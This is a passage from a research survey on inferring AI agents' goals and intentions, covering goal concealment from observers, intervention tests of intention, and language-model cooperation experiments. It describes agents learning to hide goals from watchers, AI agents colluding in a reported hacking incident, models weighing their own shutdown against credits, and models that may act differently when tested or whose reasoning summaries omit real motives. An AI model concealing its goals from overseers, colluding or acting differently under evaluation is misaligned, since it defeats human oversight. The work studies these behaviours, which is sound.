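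Hiding the goal had no disadvantage in that game, so the researchers built another in which it requires a longer route. An agent must pick up a key before it can open the correct door. The leader can take the key for its own door, which reveals its goal, or make a detour for a master key that opens both doors. The watcher starts closer to the doors, so it can win if it learns the goal early.

Leaders trained to reveal their goal, or without the extra term, never took the master key, and the watcher beat or tied them in nearly every episode. When training rewarded hiding, the leader learned to take the detour in about half of the training runs. The watcher beat or tied these leaders much less than half the time.

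Strouse and colleagues call the revealing policies cooperative and the hiding ones competitive, but each leader trained alone, and its reward didn't depend on a watcher. The revealing leader made its goal obvious because training rewarded it for doing so. This helped the watcher, but it isn't evidence that the leader was trying to help.

### What concealment does to the observer

If an agent's moves are equally probable under every goal, watching them doesn't change the observer's confidence about which goal it has. Neither a better model of planning nor more rounds of the same behaviour will help. On the 5-by-5 grid, an observer watching a perfectly concealing leader stays at 50% confidence until the leader turns along the top row.

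An agent usually can't conceal its goal forever, because it eventually has to go there. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) describes earlier work showing that every path has a last deceptive point, after which the real goal is the most probable one. Near the goal, trying to deceive is no longer worthwhile. An observer that sees the whole path will therefore learn the destination, but perhaps too late to act on it.

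An agent that misleads an observer can still reveal information about its goal. Suppose an agent always takes its first two steps towards the wrong goal. An observer who expects agents to step towards their real goal 90% of the time will be about 99% confident in the wrong one. But the steps carry a full bit of information, because anyone who has learned the agent's habit can infer its real goal from them. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, found that methods built to deceive a fixed observer lose much of their effect when the observer learns from past episodes. If the agent instead chose at random between a decoy and the direct route, even an observer that learns could not infer its goal from its first steps.

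Agents can also learn to conceal their preferences without being rewarded directly for concealment. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) modelled a buyer that walks to one of two fruits while a seller watches. The seller infers which fruit the buyer prefers and then sets prices for a later sale. A buyer that took this inference into account chose in ways that revealed less about its preferences, because that increased its total reward. A naive seller could be manipulated this way, while a more sophisticated one reinterpreted the buyer's choices or disregarded them.

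An agent could hide its attitude toward its partner just as it hides its destination. On the eleven-square strip, A waited beside the centre, which left an observer who had been undecided 89% confident that A was cooperative, though A lost no points by waiting. A competitor that expected to meet the same observer again could also wait, collect the same prize, and exploit the observer's trust in a later round.

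If the observer thinks one competitor in five would do this, the probability that a competitor waits rises from 2.7% to about 22%. The same wait then leaves the observer only about 50% confident that A is cooperative. The observer's confidence in a player that really was cooperating would fall just as much, because its moves are identical.

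## Testing intention by changing what the agent faces

A competitor that waits beside the goal to win an observer's trust makes the same moves as a cooperator, so inverse planning can't tell them apart. But an experimenter who controls the board can remove the possible reasons for waiting one at a time and see which removal makes the agent stop waiting.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, build a definition of intention on this idea. Their agent has beliefs about how its actions affect various outcomes, and a utility $u$ for each way that things could turn out. It does $a$ when it could have done something else from a reference set of alternatives, $\text{REF}(a)$. By doing $a$, it intends to affect the outcomes in a set $O$ if some set $O'$ that contains $O$ meets two conditions:

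1. If the outcomes in $O'$ were sure to turn out as they would under $a$, some alternative would be at least as good as $a$:

$$\mathbb{E}[u(a)]\;\le\;\max_{a'\in \text{REF}(a)}\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a'\text{ with }O'\text{ fixed as under }a)\bigr].$$

2. No smaller set would do. If only some of the outcomes in $O'$ were fixed, or none, $a$ would still be strictly better than every alternative.

The probabilities come from the agent's own beliefs, so an agent that steps into an alcove without noticing anyone coming does not intend to let its partner through, even if the partner then walks past.

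### The corridor with payoffs

Suppose agent A will reach its own goal whatever it does, so we can ignore the reward for reaching it. If A steps into the alcove, it loses 2 points for the extra moves but lets its partner through to a goal, which earns the partner 10 points. If A pushes ahead instead, it loses 3 points for the collision, and its partner backs out and scores nothing.

If A is selfish, it cares only about its own points, so it steps aside just to avoid the collision. If A is caring, it also values each of its partner's points at half a point. The table shows what each choice is worth to each version of A as the experimenter changes the rules.

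| Change to the rules | Selfish A: step aside | Selfish A: push ahead | Caring A: step aside | Caring A: push ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −2 | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| Partner gets its 10 points anyway | −2 | −3 | 3 | 2 |
| Collisions are free | −2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Both changes | −2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Guaranteeing the partner's points and seeing whether A still gives up points to step aside would not separate the two agents here, since both would rather lose 2 points than 3. Changing the numbers would not help. Once the partner's points are safe, a caring agent can gain or lose only its own points, so it chooses as a selfish agent would. If a selfish agent was already stepping aside before the change, both agents will keep doing so.

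When collisions carry no penalty, the selfish agent pushes ahead, while the caring agent still steps aside. If the experimenter also guarantees the partner's points, the caring agent pushes ahead too, which shows that it had been stepping aside to protect those points.

By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, selfish A intends only to avoid the collision, and its partner's success is a side effect. Caring A intends both to avoid the collision and to let its partner through, although it would still step aside if either outcome were guaranteed. The definition uses the larger set $O'$ to handle cases like this. In their example, a man plants a bomb because he wants two people dead. He would still plant it if either death were certain anyway, so a simpler test that fixed one outcome at a time would imply that he intended neither.

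The intention attributed to A also depends on which alternative its action is compared with. Suppose A could also let its partner through by walking all the way back to its start, but would lose 6 points by doing so. Compared with pushing ahead, selfish A uses the alcove to avoid a collision. Walking back would also avoid a collision, so compared with that, A uses the alcove to lose 4 fewer points.

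Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If his alternative was to have no job, he intends both results. If the alternative was another job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend. They suggest using a natural default as the alternative, such as doing nothing, or adding the choice that society considers moral. It would help if experimenters named the alternative before they ran the test, since they could otherwise pick one that gives the answer they expect.

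### From a definition to a test

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define what it means to intend a particular result, such as the partner's arrival. The agent must intend to affect whether the partner arrives, must think arrival is possible, and must not prefer any other possible result. Ward and colleagues show that this definition fails when luck can produce the best result. For example, an algorithm might recommend videos to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is ideal for the algorithm's score but beyond its influence. Because only the best result qualifies, the algorithm would count as intending the user to "watch" while asleep but not while awake, even though it chose the video to keep the user watching while awake.

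Ward and colleagues avoid this by fixing outcomes only in particular circumstances, and by requiring that set of circumstances to be as small as possible too. Suppose in some rounds the partner turns off before the alcove and reaches its goal by another route. If caring A steps aside every time, it intentionally brings about the partner's arrival only in the rounds when the partner needed to pass. They also prove that, under their definition, an agent can intend only what it believes its decision will cause.

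Applying this definition requires knowing what the agent believes and values. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy once that outcome is fixed, though here too the outcome may have to be fixed along with others. Their proof that the two versions agree assumes that the agent chooses well in changed surroundings and abandons its old policy when another becomes equally good. This is why the detour in the corridor has to reduce the agent's reward. Otherwise, the agent could keep stepping aside after its reason for doing so was gone, because going straight would be no better.

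Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to other researchers' experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent gets past obstacles to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the coin was directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for this agent to run right. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was right in front of it, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin.

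The first conclusion is less secure than the second. An agent that has only seen coins at the end of a level may not have learned to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. If so, the experimenters changed something the agent could not detect.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical attention.

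Another of their examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence was supposed to fix only that outcome, and Ward and colleagues suggest that it may also have revealed what the instructions were for or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm.

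### Comparing an agent with the best and worst it could have done

Recording only whether an agent changes its policy ignores how far it went to bring an outcome about. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure this by comparing the agent with other policies it could have followed. Let $P_\pi$ be the probability of the outcome under the agent's policy, and let $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest probabilities that any available policy could achieve. They define

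$$\rho=\frac{P_\pi-P_{\min}}{P_{\max}-P_{\min}},\qquad \sigma=P_{\max}-P_{\min}.$$

The intention quotient $\rho$ is 1 if the agent did everything it could to bring the outcome about and 0 if it did everything it could to prevent it. The scope of agency $\sigma$ measures how much difference the agent could have made to that outcome.

Suppose the partner gets through the corridor 90% of the time if A does its best to help, 10% if A does its best to block, and 70% under A's actual policy. Then $\rho=0.6/0.8=0.75$. If the partner also had a side passage, A might only be able to change the partner's success rate from 85% to 90%. The same $\rho$ would then mean much less, because $\sigma$ would be 0.05.

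Their case study is a car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. They model it as a Markov decision process with about 120,000 states and compute the probabilities exactly. To keep the comparison realistic, they exclude policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. They draw conclusions only when the scope is at least 0.5. A quotient of 0.75 or more then counts as evidence that the car intended the collision, and 0.25 or less as evidence that it did not.

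In the original scene, the car had a quotient of 0.73 but a scope of only 0.18, so the researchers could not reach a verdict. They then generated similar scenes that also ended in a collision, varying how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. They did this for three driving policies and averaged the results over all the scenes.

| Driving policy | Scenes examined | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Evidence that it meant to hit the pedestrian |
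| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | For |
| B | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
| C | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Against |

The original scene did little to distinguish these policies, but a single scene where the car had more influence separated them clearly. Adding more scenes did not help with policy B, because its quotient settled midway between the thresholds.

The quotient measures how well an agent's behavior serves an outcome, even if the agent serves it by accident. In the corridor with the original rules, selfish A always steps aside, so it gets a quotient of 1 for letting its partner through, the same as caring A. Removing the collision penalty lowers selfish A's quotient to 0 and leaves caring A's at 1. The extra scenes must therefore change the agent's possible reasons for acting, as well as give it more influence.

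Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an accurate model of the environment and does not reveal what the agent believes. A car that never detected a pedestrian could drive much like one that was aiming at the pedestrian. They also treat everyone except the agent under study as part of the environment, and leave cooperative and competitive intentions to future work.

### Overwriting what an agent knows about its partner

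An experimenter can also change the agent's information about its partner without changing the board. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) trained neural networks to estimate readable facts, such as where each agent was, which way it was facing and what it was carrying, and then choose actions from these estimates alone. Grupen could therefore overwrite an estimate and measure how much reward the agents lost.

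In one grid game, two agents cook tomato soup and deliver it. One kitchen had ingredients, dishes and pots on both sides, so the agents could work together or separately. Grupen describes two pairs that trained there:

- One pair divided the work. One agent took tomatoes to the pot, while the other fetched dishes and delivered the soup. When Grupen overwrote what each agent knew about its teammate, their reward collapsed.
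- In the other pair, each agent cooked on its own side of the kitchen. The same change did not reduce their reward.

Reward alone would not have shown this difference, since both pairs could complete the task. In another kitchen, a barrier forced the agents to pass items to each other, and overwriting teammate information reduced reward to almost nothing for every pair.

Grupen then overwrote one fact at a time for agents that had learned to coordinate. Only changing the direction the teammate was facing made a difference. Agents trained without that fact came to depend on whether the teammate was carrying soup. They had apparently learned to watch for one convenient cue rather than to understand what a teammate needs.

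If an agent loses reward when its information about another agent is overwritten, this shows that it depends on that information, but the other agent may be an opponent. In a game of Capture the Flag, a red agent guarding its home flag did worse when Grupen overwrote its estimates of itself, the flag and the blue team's attacker. It had to keep track of the attacker to guard the flag.

An agent may also depend on another agent it exploits. In the river-cleaning game, Agent 4 ran back and forth to clean the river. Agent 1 used its estimates of which way Agent 4 was facing and where the nearest pollution was to decide when to run to the apples that appeared where Agent 4 had been. Removing either estimate severely disrupted Agent 1's behaviour, which suggests that it relied heavily on Agent 4, but only as a source of apples.

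Two agents may lose reward together without cooperating. In the same game, the rewards of Agents 1 and 2 were correlated when Grupen overwrote estimates, but Grupen found no sign that either agent relied on what it knew about the other. When Agent 1 lost track of Agent 4 or the pollution, it collided with Agent 2 and disrupted Agent 2's work.

In the corridor, hiding the partner's position from A would disrupt A whether it was trying to help, avoid collisions or block the way, so it would be more informative to record whose points change. If collisions carry no penalty, a caring A that no longer knows its partner is coming walks straight on, which saves A 2 points but loses its partner 10. A selfish A would have walked straight on anyway, so nobody's score changes. A change in scores like the caring agent's would show that A gives something up when it notices its partner, though it might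 do so from a habit triggered by seeing a partner.

### When the agent's response misleads

Overwriting an estimate can put a policy in a situation that never arose in training. The policy may then behave erratically and lose reward, even if it made little use of the correct information. Grupen checked for this by replacing the teammate's direction with values the agent had often produced in ordinary play, and with values it had not. Reward fell in both cases, so unfamiliar values are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But a familiar value can still contradict the rest of the agent's information, as when the estimate has the teammate facing away from the pot it is filling.

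Agents can also keep doing something after the reason for it has gone. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model walk to a goal on a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. An experimenter who saw only one of those runs might conclude that the key was itself one of the model's goals.

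Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an experimenter who can redesign the environment can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. This result depends on strong assumptions, including that the agent chooses optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. Arghal and colleagues think language-model agents are unlikely to satisfy them.

Training under varied rules should make an agent's responses more reliable, as it did in CoinRun, but the rules have to vary in ways that change the agent's best choice. Suppose caring A trains under the first three sets of rules in the corridor table. Stepping aside is its best choice in all of them, so it can learn to step aside every time without taking into account whether its partner's points are guaranteed. When the experimenter makes both changes at once, A may still step aside and appear to act from habit, even though its training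 reward gave weight to its partner's points.

One remedy is to add training rounds in which a collision deducts only 1 point. Caring A should then step aside as usual (3 points, against −1 for pushing ahead) but push ahead if its partner's points are guaranteed (4 points, against 3 for stepping aside), so it has to take the guarantee into account. The experimenter can save the combination of a guarantee and penalty-free collisions for the test.

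Even when an agent responds perfectly, its motive may remain unclear, because different motives can predict the same change in behaviour. Suppose collisions carry no penalty and selfish A expects its partner to return a favour with help worth 4 points. Stepping aside is then worth 2 points to A, and pushing ahead is worth nothing. If the partner will get its points anyway, it has no favour to return, so selfish A pushes ahead, as caring A does. Telling the agents that they will never meet again would distinguish the two motives, and *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) proposes manipulating repeated interaction in a similar way with language models.

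An agent that wants an equal split, like those McKee and colleagues trained with a target of 45°, may also stop stepping aside once its partner's points are guaranteed. If A's prize is 10 points, the guarantee makes the split equal without any detour. The experimenter could distinguish this agent from caring A by dropping the guarantee and giving the partner a 20-point head start. Caring A would still step aside, because another 10 points for its partner would be worth 5 to it. The agent that wants an equal split would push ahead, because its partner already has more points.

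## Language-model agents: finding the reason for cooperation

A trained grid agent may not detect that an experimenter has changed the rules. Language models largely avoid this problem because they receive the rules as text. Without retraining a model, an experimenter can tell it that collisions no longer carry a penalty or that it will never meet its partner again. The prompt can also set how much weight the model gives its partner's points, for example by instructing it to maximise the group's total.

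Telling a language model to be selfish doesn't guarantee selfish play, because tendencies learned in training persist across prompts. Its training data probably include many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it may give the textbook answer. Unlike a Q-learner, it can state reasons for a choice, but those may not be the reasons that produced the choice.

### Language models on a grid

Mu and colleagues used two boards of their shared-reward version of the coloured-goal game to study theory of mind, the ability to reason about what another agent is thinking. The agents ran on LLaMA-3.3-70B. The researchers fixed each agent's reasoning depth at level 0, 1 or 2. As in level-k planning, agents above level 0 assume their partner is one level below them.

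The table gives the average number of steps until both agents arrived, over 30 runs. Runs stopped after 30 steps, and failed runs count as 30 steps. Ranges cover both ways of assigning the agents to the starting positions.

| Levels of the two agents | First board | Second board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 and 1 | 23.4 | 30 |
| 2 and 2 | 29.7 | 30 |
| 0 and 2 | 28.2 to 30 | 29.9 to 30 |
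| 0 and 1 | 6.0 | 7.1 to 8.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 5.9 to 6.1 | 7.1 to 7.9 |

Agents one level apart finished quickly, and other pairs mostly got stuck. For example, two level-1 agents can each expect the other to go straight ahead, so both give way. These agents had no competitive motive, but an observer who saw two of them obstruct each other for 30 steps might well call them competitors.

Mu and colleagues also built an agent that estimates its partner's level from how well each level has predicted the partner's moves. It worked well with every fixed-level partner. But when two of these agents were paired and each always used its best predictor, they averaged 20.9 steps on the first board and 27.2 on the second. A version that chose among the predictors with some randomness took 7.6 and 8.6 steps.

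*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies open conflict on an 8-by-8 grid. Two factions of three agents, Blue and Red, gather resources for their own building projects over 40 turns. Agents can also give, steal and attack, but they cannot see each other's factions, so an attack on a teammate may be a mistake. Each faction follows a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules ranked by priority. The language model GPT-OSS-120B rewrote the rules over 30 generations, and the search kept versions that scored well.

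Red's first rule was to attack or steal from the other team, but its score depended only on its own building progress, survival and not attacking teammates. With Blue's rules held fixed, Red's rules evolved towards gathering resources for its own projects. Blue's score stayed between 0.65 and 0.73, and the correlation between the two teams' scores was only 0.09.

The researchers then made the search maximise Red's score minus Blue's ($\lambda=-1$). Blue's score fell as low as 0.54 in some generations, though Red still trailed Blue by 0.27 on average. Red's original instruction to sabotage had been a poor predictor of its agents' behaviour because the search rewarded something else.

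A search for pure hostility can still produce fairly mild behaviour. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded Red only for lowering Blue's score, Red did the most damage in the fifth generation, cutting Blue's score to 0.13. Productive rules then returned to Red's constitution, and by the end Blue was scoring 0.49. This drift disappeared when the researchers tested each version on five random seeds instead of two, so noisy scores were partly the cause. A short hand-written program that walked up to opponents and attacked them eliminated all of Blue by turn 8. Red's mildness was therefore due more to a weak search than to goodwill. Most of these results come from single runs.

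### Own energy or everyone's

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single sentence about the goal can change, although its simulation has no board. It describes a survival economy in which five small language models use energy for every token they generate, with larger models using more per token. They earn energy by answering exam questions, worth 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty. An agent that runs out of energy stops, and only a donation can restart it.

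The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its own energy in one condition and the total energy of all agents in the other. They ran each condition five times, for up to 30 rounds.

Agents with the individual goal never donated. With the shared goal, one agent spent 29% of its actions on donations and three others spent between 3% and 13%. Nearly all the donations went to the two larger models, which kept running out of energy. Donating badly hurt some donors. The agent that donated most ran out of energy in two of the five runs, though it had never done so under the individual goal.

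These donations were not clearly instrumental. Although the agents had a goal that donations might serve, reviving the two larger models probably lowered the total that the donors were supposed to maximise. Under the individual goal, where no donations affected the figures, those models gained only 0.55 and 0.38 units for every unit they spent. The donors may have misjudged the effect of reviving them, or treated the shared goal as an instruction to keep every agent running.

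When Hansen and colleagues removed the extra charge for larger models, no agent ran out of energy and none donated, even with the shared goal. This result fits either explanation, because moving energy between two active agents doesn't change the total or rescue anyone.

The researchers also gave agents an easy way to make a job worthless to everyone. Only one agent used it, four times in all, and always under the individual goal. But sabotage used up a turn, so a selfish agent would also have avoided it. Counting only sabotage would have missed how agents used advice, which required them to give up less. Under the individual goal, they more often recommended the same job to several others, who would then have to split the reward. They also sometimes recommended that others donate to them.

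### Cooperation that helps nobody

A donor in the Energy Society keeps another agent running. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models contribute even when nobody benefits. Six players start with 40 units each and, in each of ten rounds, contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool they never get back. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability $p$.

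If everyone contributes a fair share of 20 units, each player keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each can expect $40(1-p)$. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only when $p$ is above one half. With $p=0$, contributing destroys units, so neither self-interest nor concern for the others is a reason to do it.

Four of the five models contributed anyway when all six players were copies of the same model. The original prompt said that the group "must" reach the target and called the loss a "disaster", but contributions persisted when the wording was neutral. Contributions fell in most models when the prompt also stated that only the player's own payoff mattered. Even a player that cared about the others had no reason to contribute, so the added statement may have reduced contributions by getting the models to calculate rather than by making them less generous.

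Several models hardly changed their contributions as the risk changed, even though they correctly picked the more profitable strategy at different levels of risk when asked separately. Ignorance of the payoffs therefore does not fully explain their behaviour. Huynh and colleagues call such flat behaviour a default, a term they use to describe what a model does, not how it reasons. A test cannot distinguish such a default from concern for others if it includes only situations where generosity helps someone.

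### Four ways to separate the reasons

In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of OpenAI agents that worked together in a hacking incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Some of the agents appeared to sacrifice their own chances of success for the group. Perrault and Wilder, in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (October 2026), argue that the public evidence cannot show whether the agents valued each other's success or had instrumental reasons to help. The two explanations lead to different predictions when an agent's rewards conflict with those of its copies. An agent that values its copies' success should still help them, whereas an agent that helps them because they share its goals should stop.

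They organise the possible reasons in a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing influences another. Simplified, it contains three routes to a choice:

```
direct benefit to the model     -> own interest -> choice
later benefit from having helped -> own interest -> choice
concern for the partner         ----------------> choice
```

A model's beliefs about its partner affect both how much it expects to benefit later from cooperating and how much it cares about the partner. It may help a similar partner because it expects their similar goals to serve its own ends, or because it cares more about partners like itself.

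A model that gives up ten credits so that its partner can have twenty may do so out of concern for the partner or because it expects a later benefit. Perrault and Wilder propose four strategies for telling these reasons apart.

| What the researcher changes | If the choice changes | If it stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A condition that affects only the later benefit, such as whether others learn of the choice | The model has an instrumental reason | That condition was probably not a reason |
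| The type of reward, to one with little later use | Giving it up for the partner is stronger evidence of concern | Refusing to give it up is no evidence of concern |
| The partner's description, keeping its instrumental value equal | Concern plays a role | Nothing follows |
| The partner's description, changing its instrumental value | Either route could explain it | This is evidence against instrumental reasons |

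For the second strategy, "change" means that the model gives something up for its partner. Each strategy rests on an assumption that the researcher has to defend. One such assumption is that publicity does not alter how much the model cares about its partner. The last strategy also assumes that the two routes do not cancel each other out exactly. Perrault and Wilder therefore recommend combining strategies that rest on different assumptions.

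### Credits, upkeep and a menu

Perrault and Wilder illustrate these strategies with a menu-choice environment. A model reads one prompt and picks one of two packages, each listing tasks and payments for the model and its partner. The environment has no board and no sequence of moves from which to infer a plan.

According to the prompt, every model pays 10 credits per round for its upkeep, and the platform permanently shuts down any model whose balance falls below zero. Credits left over are worth about a dollar each, to spend on whatever goals the model prefers. The researchers used four kinds of menu:

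| Decision | Own and partner's balance | Package that favours the partner | Package that favours the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credits | 100 and 100 | Partner earns 40 | Model earns $40\beta$ |
| Own shutdown | 9 and 20 | Partner earns 10,000; model shuts down | Model earns 1 and survives |
| Partner's shutdown | 20 and 9 | Partner earns 1 and survives | Model earns 100; partner shuts down |
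| Tasks | 20 and 20 | Partner gets more of the tasks the model prefers | Model keeps those tasks for itself |

In the credit menu, the researchers varied $\beta$ until the model was equally likely to choose either package. At that point, the model treats 40 credits for its partner like $40\beta$ credits for itself, so $\beta$ corresponds to the weight $\lambda$. But $\beta$ is only an apparent weight, because it would also be higher if the model expected favours in return.

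The task menu applies the second strategy. Both packages pay the same credits, and the model can help only by giving up work it tends to choose. Giving up that work is weaker evidence of concern if the model prefers it for practical reasons. For example, GPT Sol 5.6 preferred data annotation to tutoring, and its reasoning summaries described annotation as easier or more reliable.

There were seven descriptions of the partner. Two differed by only one word, calling the partner either the model's "own continuation" or a "fork" of it, in both cases with the same weights and context as the model. Four others described it as a copy with a different history, a different model, a different model with similar goals, or a different model with similar capabilities. The last described an unfamiliar model that had mostly used its spare resources for video games.

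### Copies, continuations and publicity

A selfish agent can have a reason to cooperate with its copy. If two copies are sure to make the same choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each may reason that if it cooperates, the other will too. This reasoning is controversial because neither choice causes the other.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave each of nine models a score for how similar its partner was to it. When the prompt did not mention similarity, all but the oldest model, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all above that.

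A selfish calculation can produce a switch like this. Suppose the payoffs are $R=3$, $P=1$, $S=0$ and $T=4$, and the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability $b$. If the partner otherwise makes the opposite choice, cooperating yields $3b$ on average and defecting yields $b+4(1-b)$, so cooperating is better when $b>\tfrac23$. If the partner otherwise defects, cooperating still yields $3b$ but defecting yields 1, and the threshold falls to $\tfrac13$. The models' written reasoning fits this account. Individual payoff appeared in it regularly, and the idea that similar reasoners choose alike appeared more often as similarity rose, while the group's welfare was mostly absent.

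The "continuation" and the "fork" are equally similar to the model, so this calculation should treat them alike, but GPT Sol 5.6 treated them differently. It was usually willing to be shut down so that its continuation could earn 10,000 credits, but almost never so that a fork could. It also gave up preferred tasks most often for its continuation, nearly half the time. Perrault and Wilder use the third strategy to attribute the difference to other-regarding preferences.

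Alternatively, the word "continuation" may lead the model to count the partner as itself. GPT Sol was also quite willing to let its continuation be shut down in return for 100 credits of its own, as though the two shared one account and only the total mattered. A model that cared only about itself, but defined "itself" broadly, would do the same. Perrault and Wilder acknowledge that models may not draw a strict line between themselves and others, which makes the term "other-regarding" hard to apply here.

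GPT Sol's cooperation with other partners looked more instrumental. When the prompt said that future partners would see its choices, it put more weight on its partner's credits and gave up more preferred tasks. It did not become more willing to accept its own shutdown, or less willing to let its partner be shut down. GLM 5.3 also became more generous towards less similar partners when its choices were public. But it put some value on preventing a partner's shutdown whether or not its choices were public, which Perrault and Wilder take as a sign of concern.

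Claude Fable 5.1 treated almost every partner generously. It valued their credits as much as its own, accepted its own shutdown to keep them running, and took work it preferred less so that theirs would improve. Publicity made little difference to how it behaved. The researchers therefore attribute most of its cooperation to non-instrumental reasons.

That conclusion goes slightly further than the test supports. The test rules out one later benefit, a good reputation, but publicity also wouldn't affect a habit of choosing whichever package looks generous. The credit menu shows that Fable responds to amounts, so the habit can't be simply to favour the partner every time, but it could still be to choose the larger total. None of the four menus includes a package that looks generous but helps nobody, the kind of option that exposed the defaults in Huynh and colleagues' game.

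The main exception was the partner that played video games, which Fable was more willing to let shut down. The fourth strategy cannot explain why. Fable may care less about such a partner, or may think that its credits will do less good.

In a final setting, each model was told that it was in an evaluation used for training, that the evaluation was repeated many times, and that its reward was its average number of credits. Under these rules, copies can do well by following a policy of helping each other, but GPT Sol and GLM became less cooperative in nearly all choices. Fable began to value credits earned by its continuation or fork more than those earned by other partners, and became more willing to let copies shut down for credits. Perrault and Wilder interpret Fable's changes as maximising the total earned by models that behave alike. For GPT Sol and GLM, the simplest explanation is that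 the prompt had named their own credits as the goal.

### Stated reasons

Much of this experimental work would be unnecessary if models reliably wrote down why they cooperated. Perrault and Wilder tested whether they do, using two changes in behaviour, one caused by making choices public and the other by the video-game description. They used GPT Sol to label whether each response mentioned the corresponding reason, such as reputation, and agreed with its labels in 90% of the 50 examples they checked by hand.

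The researchers could read GLM's full reasoning. In most settings, responses that mentioned the reason accounted for most of the change. In one exception, GLM treated the video-game player differently when assigning tasks, but its reasoning did not clearly attribute this to the video games. For the other two models, the researchers saw only summaries. Fable's summaries reflected most, but not all, of its changes. Several of GPT Sol's changes were understated or almost absent in its summaries.

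A reason may therefore be missing because the model never wrote it down or because the summary left it out. This uncertainty also limits what Kundu and colleagues can conclude when their models cite individual payoff. Their evidence is stronger where the stated reason and the behaviour agree, as when cooperation rises with the similarity score. Even then, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku responded to scores that were only random noise.

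### A grid version of the third strategy

The following example applies the third strategy to the corridor instead of a menu. Agent A stands beside the alcove, and its partner is walking towards it. If A steps aside, it loses 2 points and lets the partner earn 10. Collisions carry no penalty, this is the last meeting, and nobody will see the record. The partner can only walk straight ahead, so A cannot reason that a copy of itself would make the same choice.

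The experimenter changes one word in the partner's description and also runs a version in which the partner gets its 10 points anyway. The percentages are invented.

| Description of the partner | A steps aside when the partner needs it | A steps aside when the partner gets its points anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own continuation | 85% | 10% |
| Fork | 40% | 10% |

The drop from 85% to 10% would show that A usually steps aside for the sake of the partner's points. The remaining 10% could be habit or error. Reputation and return favours cannot explain the difference between 85% and 40%, because neither partner offers them. A might care more about a continuation than about a fork, or might count the continuation's points as its own. If A stepped aside 85% of the time for both partners, the comparison would not show whether it cared about either, though the guarantee would still help to rule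 out habit.

Unlike choices from a menu, A's moves in the grid could show that it was responding to its partner's need to get through as well as to the description. They would show this if A stepped aside only once its partner had passed the last turning. But the model would also have to navigate, and a wrong turn could look like a refusal to help.

### Measuring separate properties

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Tilli doubts that experiments like these can provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world. One objection is that results from simple games generalise poorly, while in complex games it is hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Another is that current models are sensitive to wording, and their training data probably included the classic games. Models may also cooperate because they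 are bad at pursuing their goals, which could be falsely reassuring. Finally, they may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

Results from 2026 support the concern about wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20 both defected in Kundu and colleagues' plain Prisoner's Dilemma. Huynh and colleagues tested both models and three others in a different game, and four of the five contributed even at zero risk, when contributing brought no benefit. At least one of the two models therefore defected in the first game but gave units away needlessly in the second, though the models' reasoning settings may have differed between the studies. A single score for cooperativeness would make little sense for such a model.

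Findings from one environment may not hold in another. Kumar and colleagues' search for purely hostile rules drifted away from hostility on the grid but stayed hostile in a public goods game, where agents had fewer actions to choose from. Incompetence can also make cooperative agents look competitive, as when Mu and colleagues' agents blocked each other while sharing a reward.

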